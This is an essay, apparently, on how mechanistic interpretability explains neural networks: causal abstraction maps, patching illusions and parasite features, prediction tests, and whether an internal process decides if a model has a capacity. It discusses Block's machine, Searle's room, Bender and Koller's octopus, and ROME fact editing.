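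Suppose a device adds 7 and 8 by looking up row 7, column 8 in a table. A map could translate this state as "units digit 5, carry 1". Under this map, resetting the carry to 0 could mean moving the device to row 2, column 3, where the table contains 5. The device then returns 5, as would a device that carries the 1 and had its carry reset. A map that did this for every pair of digits would make the table look like a device that carries, although nothing in the table stores a carry.

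Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task, if there is no limit on the map and a few conditions hold. The most important conditions are that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activations that would lead to it. The first means that no layer loses information about the input, so a map can compute any variable the algorithm needs. The second means that the map can always select activations that produce the output the algorithm requires after a patch.

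Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, and the task of choosing between two names. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or second name in the sentence is repeated. A flexible nonlinear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million weights, the nonlinear map's accuracy was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

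The theorem doesn't apply if maps are restricted to linear functions, but a network may encode some variables nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Sutter and colleagues compare it to the older debate about how powerful a probe should be, which was never settled. They recommend linear maps if there is reason to think the relevant variables are encoded linearly, and otherwise see no alternative to weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

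The same problem arose in an older philosophical debate about computation, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object runs almost any program if we may map its physical states to the program's states in any way we like. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that even a very contrived map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets us control the network through the algorithm's variables. But it denies that every such map explains much. It considers allowing only a narrower class of maps, or requiring an independent account of what the internal states represent, and gives most weight to whether the map helps predict the network's behavior on new inputs.

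The maps in the Pythia experiments did badly by this standard. Their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

A limit on maps can also be too strict. In the network that compares two pairs of objects, Geiger and colleagues found no separate groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but they did find a match after rotating the activations. A researcher who allowed no translation at all would have rejected an explanation that works well.

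### Illusions from patching a direction

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues (2024) described an illusion that can arise when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole set of activations. It requires one direction that distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, and another that is dormant, meaning that the activations along it stay the same for all normal inputs but would change the output if something altered them.

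The adding device has both. Its lamp shows the carry, and its peg can raise the answer by ten. If we write the device's state as (lamp, peg), it is (1, 0) for 7 + 8 and (0, 0) for 7 + 1. Patching either part alone from 7 + 8 into 7 + 1 doesn't change the answer.

Researchers could now patch the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The strength along it is 0.71 for 7 + 8 and 0 for 7 + 1. Giving the 7 + 1 run a strength of 0.71 changes its state to 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (0.5, 0.5), which moves the peg halfway. If that is enough to trigger the peg, the answer changes from 8 to 18. The researchers would then seem to have found the carry, even though the gear that actually holds it hasn't moved.

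Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that an intervention can change activations in a direction that doesn't affect later layers without being misleading. A real representation may lie only partly along the directions that do affect them. They also argued that an explanation found with such an intervention can still help predict and control a model. This is a fair defence of the method's usefulness, but it doesn't show that the method accurately explains how a network works.

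Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the second direction need not be dormant. A model may use both directions for unrelated purposes, and a linear map can join them into a "parasite feature" that appears to carry out a step the model never performs. They prove this is always possible if the two directions separate inputs and outputs clearly enough.

The first demonstration uses an invented grammar rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". A search for a linear map found an intervention on Pythia-1B that made the model behave as if it followed this rule. No one would mistake that for a discovery about the model, but the second demonstration is more worrying because it concerns the carry in two-digit addition, which researchers had seriously proposed as a variable in language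 models.

If Llama 3.1 8B holds a carry, one should be able to run it on 27 + 64, patch in the absence of a carry from 18 + 11, and get 81 instead of 91. Maps limited to rotations had failed to do this. Sutter and colleagues allowed the map to stretch and skew two dimensions after the rotation, and the interventions then worked well. But further tests suggested that the model was not using these dimensions to add:

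- The direction that distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. For a real feature, the grammatical number of a subject, the two directions could be lined up.
- Removing both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
- The same information about the carry could be used to change the answer by amounts other than ten.

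These results show that a high score for interchange interventions can't establish by itself that a model carries, even when the map is linear. Llama might still hold a carry elsewhere, and the small loss of accuracy isn't conclusive, because other components may have compensated.

### Prediction as a tie-breaker

If two explanations agree on all the evidence so far, the next step is to find an input on which they disagree. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires choosing a grammatical gender. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that causes the model to use the masculine form could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first would mean that the model infers people's gender from their profession.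 To distinguish the two explanations, we need an example that isn't in the training data, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor.

The same reasoning applies to whole algorithms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that if a network compares two pairs of objects by first checking whether the objects in each pair match, it should also succeed with new objects, such as arrows pointing up or down, as long as it can tell them apart. If it fails, its internal state represents sameness only for a limited range of objects.

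That paper cites Huang and colleagues (2025) as evidence that this works for language models. One task was to judge whether a price lies between two others, and a variant might give the prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Knowing where a model holds the relevant variables helped predict its behavior on variants where other methods could fail. The researchers used only linear maps. Models tended to answer correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

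A successful prediction doesn't confirm every part of an explanation. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted from the circuit in GPT-2 small that repeating "Mary" would cause errors. Their general idea that the model discards repeated names was right, but when they looked at how it processed these sentences, they found that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account had not covered.

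*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to turn prediction on new inputs into a competition. (AIMO stands for AI Mathematical Olympiad.) Each entry receives a difficult mathematical problem, a model that has solved it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. The entry must predict whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions. For each problem, mathematicians have written a short program that calculates the right answer for any version.

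There are 150 problems for developing methods and 30 secret ones for the final test. With at least eight models, this gives about 1,200 cases for development and 240 for testing. Half the problems have never appeared on the internet, so a model can't have memorised them.

The organisers tried two simple methods on a model with eight billion weights. A probe trained on the model's activations was right 58% of the time (± 7.5 points), and a method based on signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time (± 10). The probe's result is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance, and the better method doesn't use any explanation of the steps the model takes to solve a problem.

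The competition is a limited test of how-explanations because an entry could win by finding an internal signal that correlates with failure, without anyone understanding why it does. Štefánik and colleagues also mention Li and colleagues (2025), who look for signs of generalisation in attention patterns. A purely statistical link there would have the same limitation. Prediction is therefore most useful for choosing between explanations that already match a network's internal states.

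Lee and colleagues want claims about a network's internals to be falsifiable and reproducible as well as predictive. They think many current claims fall short, because changing a supposed feature affects several behaviours at once, or affects similar inputs differently. They cite a dictionary element for refusing requests that was found in chat-formatted text but did not carry over to ordinary web text. Barez and colleagues see such demands as part of a wider call for higher scientific standards in the field.

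### One correct explanation or several

Researchers disagree about whether to expect a single correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that every network has one ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, which they call the "ur-explanation". A proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. On this view, the thousands of explanations of the XOR network show only that the tests are too weak.

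Williams and colleagues think the right level of description depends on its purpose, and they criticise the assumption that a network has a "One True Decomposition". They think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. For instance, someone who wants to detect deception may need a different description from someone who wants to control a model's outputs.

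Méloux and colleagues leave both possibilities open. If the aim is to predict and control a network, they see little harm in having several working explanations. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. But they deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification, so the variety they found doesn't come from describing the network at different levels.

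Williams and colleagues are right about explanations at different levels, but their argument is weaker when two explanations make conflicting claims about the same step. The Clock and Pizza algorithms predict different outputs as the distance between the two numbers varies, so researchers could find out which one a given network used. Accepting both as useful perspectives on that network would have been a mistake.

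The belief in a unique explanation is a good reason to keep looking for such differences, but researchers may not find one. Two explanations of the XOR network might agree on every input and every intervention anyone can think of. Either would then work equally well for predicting or controlling the network. The choice between them could still matter to someone who wants to know whether a device adds by carrying. With a permissive enough map, people could control a table of sums exactly as if it carried digits, even though the table has no answer for 13 + 48.

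## The argument that a cognitive capacity depends on how results are produced

Many people would say that a device that carries digits can really add, while a table of every sum of two numbers below 100 only stores the answers. Yet both give the same answers to those sums. If this intuition is right, a neural network's outputs may not show whether it can reason, understand a sentence or exercise any other cognitive capacity. The argument has four steps:

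1. Whether a system has a cognitive capacity depends partly on the process that produces its behaviour.
2. The same behaviour can come from a process that amounts to the capacity or from one that doesn't.
3. Therefore, behaviour alone can't settle whether a network has the capacity.
4. To settle it, one needs a how-explanation of the network.

Step 2 requires more than a difference in process, because two devices can both be adding even if one carries digits with gears and the other with transistors.

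Step 2 also depends on what "behaviour" covers. If it means only the answers observed so far, step 2 is easy to accept. BERT, for example, did well on common tests of inference by using a rule of thumb about overlapping words. If "behaviour" means everything a system would do in any situation, step 2 is much more controversial, because then no further test could expose the wrong process.

### Block's machine of stored conversations

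The best-known defence of step 1 is the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block uses "psychologism" to mean the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. Intelligence here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Simple programs can fool human judges, which is a weakness of the test. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords, and his secretary wanted to talk to it in private. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father.

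Block therefore removes the judge and considers a better definition that treats intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. The usual objections to defining mental states by behaviour don't refute this definition. A paralysed person still has the capacity, even if they can't exercise it. An actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

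Block's counterexample is a machine that does exactly that:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which the second person's remarks are all sensible. The list is finite, because people can type only a finite number of different texts in an hour. To make the answers convincing, the programmers imagine how one particular person would reply, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
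2. When a user types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. When the user replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

The machine satisfies the definition, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever joke, one of the programmers thought of that joke. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that the person copying them is brilliant.

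However, the simplicity of the process matters most. Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if the list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers.

Some critics reply that the flaw is in the machine's conversation and that its internal process is irrelevant. They point out, for instance, that it couldn't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished the list. Block answers that this shows only ignorance, since someone stranded on an island for 25 years would also know nothing of recent events but could still be intelligent.

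### What the example excludes

Block thinks that a system can be intelligent without working as people do. Suppose humans had long traded with Martians, read their journals and enjoyed their films, and then psychologists discovered that Martian minds work very differently from ours. For example, one species might reason directly with sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of process doesn't count as intelligent.

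The example therefore supports a weak form of step 1. It gives a clear case of a process that isn't intelligent, but doesn't establish which processes are. Block suggests that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits he can't say much more.

Block also describes computers that imitate a person by calculating how every particle in the person's body moves, or how every neuron changes. Block calls these arguably unintelligent too, but concedes that the argument for this is incomplete. Intuitions about them are less reliable because their processing is complex.

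It is also unclear how far Block's example of stored conversations applies to language models. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that these models are not literally machines that search through stored conversations. They memorise some of their training data word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they produce texts that the data don't contain. Denying on Block's grounds that a language model is intelligent therefore requires showing that its process resembles such a search in the relevant ways, and this takes at least part of a how-explanation.

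### Could such a machine exist?

A common objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block uses an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

A smaller machine would store only one reply to each remark the user might make at each point in the conversation. It would still need 10¹⁵ replies to the first remark, 10³⁰ to the second and 10⁹⁰ to the sixth. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few to store the replies to the sixth remark even if each atom could hold a whole reply.

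Block replies that the machine needs only to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence, because such a definition has to hold for imaginary cases too. This is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence by behaviour. Block adds that a smaller machine might be feasible if it used a vocabulary of 850 words and some of Weizenbaum's tricks, and only had to converse as well as an ordinary, easily distracted person. But he accepts that tricks like these only delay the explosion in the number of conversations.

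The objection is more effective against step 3. If a machine talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the user chooses, it can't be using a complete list of conversations, because no such list would fit in the universe. Broad success is therefore evidence about the process. But it rules out only processes that need about as much storage as the list, not a large collection of shortcuts that each work for many inputs. Such shortcuts are the more realistic worry about neural networks.

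There are two distinct claims about why process matters. The constitutive claim is that having a capacity partly consists in using the right process. If this is true, two systems that would behave identically in every possible situation could still differ in whether they understand. Block argues for this claim, and it is the one made in step 1.

The weaker, evidential claim is that knowing the process is the best evidence that a system has the capacity. Someone might think that being able to add just means giving the right answer to any sum, and still want to look inside the device. If they find that it carries digits, they can expect it to get untried sums right.

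The evidential claim doesn't depend on imaginary machines, because real tests always cover a limited number of cases. It supports only a weaker version of step 4, in which a how-explanation is valuable but not always necessary. Millière and Buckner similarly regard performance as defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further evidence can overturn it, and recommend both careful behavioural experiments and interventions on a model's internals.

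### Searle's room

Another thought experiment appears to support step 1 but has quite different consequences. Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) criticises "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. Its main example is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader asked whether he ate the hamburger would answer no, although this isn't in the story. Schank's program could give answers of the same kind.

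Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese symbols and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which ones to pass out of the room. Unknown to Searle, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and the outgoing ones are answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't either.

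Searle argues that no set of formal rules is enough for understanding, because a person could follow any such rules without understanding anything. He says this goes beyond the point that different processes can produce the same outputs. On his view, understanding comes from the causal powers of the brain, and running a program isn't enough to produce those powers.

If this is right, step 1 is true, but step 4 is of little use for neural networks. Most how-explanations of networks describe algorithms and the states that carry them out, and according to Searle, no algorithm would show that a network understands. So we can't treat the room as just another version of Block's machine.

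The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the system as a whole does understand Chinese. Searle answers that someone could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because a process inside a person may have abilities that the person can't report or use in other ways. For example, a person's visual system can work out distances from the differences between the images in the two eyes, even if the person knows nothing about the geometry involved. Searle insists that the memorised system would know only which squiggle follows which, and not that one of them refers to hamburgers. But that is the point in dispute, and his story gives too little detail about the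 rules to settle it.

Unlike Searle, Block thinks that some systems in which little people push symbols around would be intelligent. He thinks others would not be, because their states don't affect one another in the ways human mental states do. If Block is right, a how-explanation could provide evidence of understanding, because it describes how a network's states affect one another.

### The octopus

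In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that, unlike Block's machine, can learn. As Grzankowski retells the story, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Its replies may be convincing, but it seems not to know what "coconut" means.

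Bender and Koller use "meaning" for the relation between a piece of language and what someone intends to communicate with it. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning, and that we can know this before examining the trained system. Their argument is mainly about what a system learned from, so a how-explanation would add little to their octopus thought experiment, as with Searle's Chinese room.

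The example shows that flexible learning and convincing replies don't guarantee understanding. It is less convincing as proof that training on text can never produce understanding, because it is largely a premise of the story that the octopus learns only statistical patterns. Whether a real network learns anything more is an empirical question. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model can only predict tokens because developers trained it to do that. Many recent models also learn from images, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly.

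Grzankowski agrees that the octopus lacks something, but rejects the explanation that it doesn't comprehend that the signals have meaning. Requiring a system to comprehend its signals before it can count as understanding language is nearly circular. Grzankowski instead looks for a condition that researchers could check by examining how a system works.

### "Sparks" of intelligence in GPT-4

Grzankowski developed this condition in response to a 2023 paper by Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of artificial general intelligence. They based this on GPT-4's answers to questions about mathematics, programming, vision, medicine, law and psychology.

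Bubeck and colleagues knew that GPT-4 might have memorised answers, so they often asked it to combine ideas in unusual ways. They regarded the ability to bring together information from different fields as a key measure of intelligence. From one conversation about mathematics, they concluded that GPT-4 had shown "profound understanding" and that a mistake in its reasoning didn't count against this. They acknowledged that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal.

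Grzankowski first objects that tests designed for humans and animals rely on background knowledge that doesn't carry over to language models. In a false-belief test, for example, a child has to predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. If the child points to the right place, psychologists infer that the child has reasoned about the other person's belief. The inference is reasonable partly because adults pass the test by thinking, and because there is good evidence from evolution and neuroscience that children's brains work similarly.

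The same applies, to a lesser extent, to a crow that bends a straw to get food out of a bottle. Researchers can vary the task to check that the crow isn't following a fixed routine, and they know its brain resembles a human's in important ways. GPT-4 runs on computer chips and learned from a vast amount of text, much of it written by people who could already pass the tests. Grzankowski concludes that a test good enough for children may not be good enough for GPT-4, not that GPT-4 can't be intelligent.

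The second criticism is that a system can imitate intelligent behaviour without being intelligent. Unusual questions help to exclude a system that follows a script, such as Block's machine. They don't help to exclude one like the octopus, which learns flexibly but may not be sensitive to meaning. In a real case, the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's movements. People discovered this with better behavioural tests, so the case supports examining the process only if such tests are unavailable or inconclusive.

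### Recognising other minds

People routinely attribute understanding to each other without a how-explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists the "other minds reply" among the standard responses to Searle. According to this reply, if good conversation is enough evidence that a neighbour understands Chinese, it should also be enough evidence that a machine does.

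Grzankowski's point about similarity provides an answer. We already have good reason to believe that our neighbour's mind works roughly like our own, so we don't need to investigate it each time. We are combining evidence from behaviour with knowledge, even if indirect, of the process that produces it.

This can't be the whole answer, because people recognised one another's minds long before they knew anything about neurons or evolution. They might have relied on more obvious similarities, such as having similar bodies and growing up in similar ways. But in Block's example, people learn about the Martians mainly by talking, trading and working with them, and it seems reasonable to consider them intelligent before anyone has examined how their minds work. If so, rich and varied behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence even without known similarities. A language model, unlike the Martians,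 learned from human conversations and might reproduce the signs of thought in them, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence, though still some evidence.

### Processing guided by meaning

Grzankowski proposes that cognition requires a system to manipulate symbols at least partly because of what they mean. A soprano may shatter a glass by singing the word "love", but the word's meaning plays no part, since any other word at the same pitch and volume would have had the same effect. Similarly, a computer might process a symbol without being affected by what it stands for.

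To explain how meaning could make a difference, Grzankowski uses Dretske's account, on which a state represents something if the system recruited it to do a job because it indicated that thing. A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature and switches on the boiler, but an engineer gave it that job. An animal can acquire such a state by learning. Grzankowski thinks training might also give a neural network such states, which would have meaning of their own and not just the meaning engineers assign to them.

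Grzankowski then applies this criterion to two networks and reaches opposite conclusions. GPT-2 small correctly continues "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", but it does so by discarding "John", the name that occurs twice in the prompt. Grzankowski considers this mechanical pattern matching, not competence with indirect objects. A competent speaker might instead rely on the fact that John is the giver and that people don't usually give things to themselves. There may be other competent ways to complete the sentence, including ways that no human uses, but Grzankowski doubts that counting names is one of them.

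The case for Othello-GPT is stronger, because editing its internal representation of the board changes the moves it predicts in the appropriate way. Grzankowski thinks that if this representation guides the predictions because of what it represents, the network shows a real spark of intelligence, though it may still not be an intelligent Othello player. Grzankowski is cautious partly because it is unclear what the representation is about. The network has never received input from a physical board, so it may represent the board only as an abstract structure.

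The contrast between the two networks is less sharp than it seems. Some heads in GPT-2 small signal that a name has occurred before, and later heads use this signal to choose the answer. Training presumably strengthened these connections because the signal indicates repetition. By Dretske's standard, then, GPT-2 small may also be guided by what its states represent. Grzankowski accepts that the network might have genuine representations of repeated words, but denies that these amount to linguistic competence.

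The verdicts therefore depend on a further judgement about which representations a capacity requires. For indirect objects, Grzankowski leaves that judgement to linguistics. Each verdict also concerns a single task, so the shortcut doesn't show that GPT-2 small lacks linguistic competence in general.

Even so, using how-explanations this way is better than giving a machine a test designed for children. Researchers first say which processes would count as competence, then check whether the network uses one. Grzankowski sets aside whether such a process constitutes the capacity and requires only that the two be connected closely enough to justify inferring the capacity from the process. The method is therefore compatible with both the evidential claim and the constitutive one.

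### Interpretationism

Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett, reject step 1, at least for beliefs and desires. They hold that a system has these states if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour and reliably predicts what it will do. If someone regularly takes an umbrella when the forecast is bad, we can explain this by saying they believe it will rain and want to stay dry. On this view, it doesn't matter which internal states produce the behaviour.

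Block's machine is a problem for this position, because its conversation would fit a rich set of beliefs and desires. Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper in 1978. Block reports that Dennett proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each additional step multiplies the resources needed. This definition excludes Block's machine, which relies on stored conversations.

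Block replies that anyone who makes this amendment has conceded the main point, because intelligence then depends partly on the internal process. It is also unclear how strict the new condition is. If a system only has to delay the explosion for long enough, some version of Block's machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion entirely, humans might not qualify, since nobody has shown that human thinking avoids it. Block is right that the amendment implies a form of step 1, but a very mild one, because it restricts how much computation a system may use and doesn't require any particular representations.

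Grzankowski's example of two mortgage models shows another way patterns of behaviour might leave something out. Neither model approves any Hispanic applicants. One responds to a strange, financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide with ethnicity, while the other represents ethnicity and uses it. Grzankowski considers both unacceptable but thinks only the second implements racism. An interpretationist could reply that the models would behave differently from each other if the strange property no longer coincided with ethnicity. The example therefore refutes only the view that observed behaviour is enough, which interpretationists don't have to hold.

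Behaviour may already be enough to answer some of these questions for existing language models. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner describes how earlier models such as GPT-3 respond angrily to an insult but show no anger if someone deletes the insult from the prompt. If a user repeatedly tells such a model that it is wrong, it may switch back and forth between contradictory opinions. An interpretationist could conclude from this, without examining any weights, that the model has no stable opinions.

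In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) treat the stability of a model's outputs as the crucial question. They argue that language models have robust internal representations, but that beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act. They find that models' behaviour in games suggests, but does not establish, that they have goals and plans. If they are right, even a complete account of a model's representations would not settle whether it has beliefs and desires.

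### Capability without a particular mechanism

The conditional analysis of model abilities is another account of what a model can do that doesn't require a particular mechanism. It adapts the old idea that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. On this account, a model can perform a task if there are conditions, such as a suitably worded prompt, in which its output is reliably correct when that output is best explained as directed at the task.

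Being directed at a task plays the role of trying, but doesn't imply that the model has intentions. The analysis includes a behavioural test for this directedness, which is that the output should change when, and only when, the input changes in a way that matters for the task.

Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly answers 57. But it will still answer 57 if the user changes 23 to 24, so it wasn't adding. If the user instead tells it to answer with a random number between 50 and 60, the model might also happen to answer 57. Replacing "+" with "plus" may then change the answer, even though the sum is the same.

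The test also shows that BERT uses a rule of thumb about overlapping words. Swapping "judge" and "lawyer" in one of two sentences can change whether that sentence follows from the other, but the rule gives the same answer because the overlapping words are the same.

Failure can also be misleading evidence about a model's abilities. Developers often train models to refuse requests for hate speech, but the right prompt may still elicit it. On the conditional analysis, this training makes the models less likely to try but leaves their ability largely unchanged.

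On this analysis, therefore, coincidental success doesn't count, which is part of the motivation for step 1. But it is more permissive than Block's view. Proponents of the analysis think it would be fair to say that someone who had memorised every Ming vase in existence could detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, a complete table of sums below 100 can add numbers below 100, because its answers depend on the numbers in the right way and it gets every sum in that range right.

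This seems right for the bare ability to produce correct sums, which is often all a user needs to know about, but it is less plausible for understanding addition. Step 1 may therefore hold for some capacities and not others, depending on whether the word for the capacity describes a result or a way of reaching it.

The proponents of the conditional analysis accept that their behavioural test can't distinguish two capacities that would never lead to different behaviour. They think understanding and mere sensitivity to word statistics may be such a pair. In these cases, they suggest examining a model's internal representations and intervening on them.

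## Which internal processes are enough for a capacity

Knowing how a network produces its answers isn't enough to tell whether it knows or understands anything. We also need a standard for which processes count as knowing or understanding, and philosophers have proposed quite different ones.

Suppose a language model correctly adds any two numbers below 100, and researchers know how it does this. One group of features estimates the size of the sum, another finds its last digit, and a third determines whether the sum is odd or even. Their outputs overlap, since the last digit already shows whether the sum is odd or even, and the model combines them to produce the answer. No part of the model carries a digit. Researchers have found similar processes in Claude 3.5 Haiku and several open models.

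### Between explicit rules and mere conformity

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding adapts a standard that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed for neural networks in 1990. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores a statement of the rule and consults it, as the expert system Cyc does with its database. At the other extreme, a system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". Testing the network on a picture of a dog with slitted pupils could show which rule fits better, but that rule would still only describe the network's behaviour.

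Davies's tacit knowledge lies between the two. The system stores no statement of the rule, but its internal causes are organised the way the rule describes. This answers W. V. Quine's objection to Noam Chomsky's account of grammar. Many sets of rules describe what speakers say, so if speakers don't explicitly represent any of them, it is unclear what determines which set guides their speech. Davies can reply that the speaker's internal causal structure determines this.

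Davies sets three constraints, which Budding illustrates with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- Semantic description: the network's inputs and outputs are about something, such as the Eiffel Tower.
- Causal systematicity: inputs that depend on the same fact go through a shared mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor.
- Syntactic structure: those inputs have an internal property in common that sends them to the shared mechanism. (This has nothing to do with grammar.)

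The main constraint on which processes are enough is causal systematicity. A network could memorise "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to Paris" separately, and give the same answers as a network that produces both through a shared mechanism. An intervention would distinguish the two networks, because changing the shared mechanism should change every answer about the tower, while changing one memorised sentence should change only that answer.

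Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the third constraint. "Coffee" produces one pattern of activations in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no exact property. Budding replies that similar patterns are enough if the network processes them in the same way. This is reasonable, but similarity alone doesn't guarantee shared processing, so showing that a network meets this weaker constraint still requires interventions.

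Even a network that meets all three constraints may not know anything in the ordinary sense. People can have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule without the concepts needed to state it, and they can use that knowledge only for certain purposes, whereas they can use a belief in many contexts. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge and defends it as a way to explain behaviour.

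### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Budding's evidence comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who tried to find where language models store facts. Using causal tracing, a form of activation patching, they added random noise to the vectors for a prompt's subject, then restored activations from a run without noise to see which ones brought back the right answer. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise on "Space Needle" reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. On average, restoring MLP activations in the early to middle layers had the largest effects.

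Meng and colleagues then edited the weights. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats an MLP layer as a memory that pairs keys with values. The key k is a vector for the subject, "Eiffel Tower", and the value is what a weight matrix W returns for that key. Without a correction that takes other subjects into account, the edit is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

The new matrix maps the key k to v\*, a value chosen to make the model answer "Rome". Its output is unchanged for any vector at right angles to k.

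After such an edit, a model usually gave the new answer to paraphrases of the prompt, and its answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that the edited layer works as a causal common factor. But the paraphrases in the test data always kept the subject's exact name, so the edit may depend on the words "Eiffel Tower" and not affect everything the model processes as being about the tower. A harder test would use a prompt that leaves out the name, such as one about "Gustave Eiffel's most famous building".

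Hase and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tested whether edits worked best where causal tracing located the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Their main score is the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. For example, if an edit raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

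At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the average score was 99%. Across facts, the correlation between score and tracing effect at this layer was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects there. At most other layers, the correlation was about zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues report similar results for other models, editing methods and datasets.

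One reason is that there was little variation to predict, since the average score was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. But these high scores also weaken Budding's argument. If an edit works in almost any layer, its success in one doesn't show that the fact was in that layer. The edit may override whatever the rest of the model retrieves, just as the peg changes the adding device's answer although the device never uses it to add.

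Budding acknowledges this problem and suggests that a common factor may be spread over several layers. Later work on factual recall supports this suggestion. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe at least two pathways that a Claude 3.5 model uses to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The words "plays" and "sport" activate features for many sports, including football. The name activates "basketball" and suppresses the alternatives. Each pathway is a shared mechanism, but neither is simply where the model stores this fact. The edits are therefore good evidence that the model doesn't keep a separate memory for each sentence, but not that a single part holds each fact.

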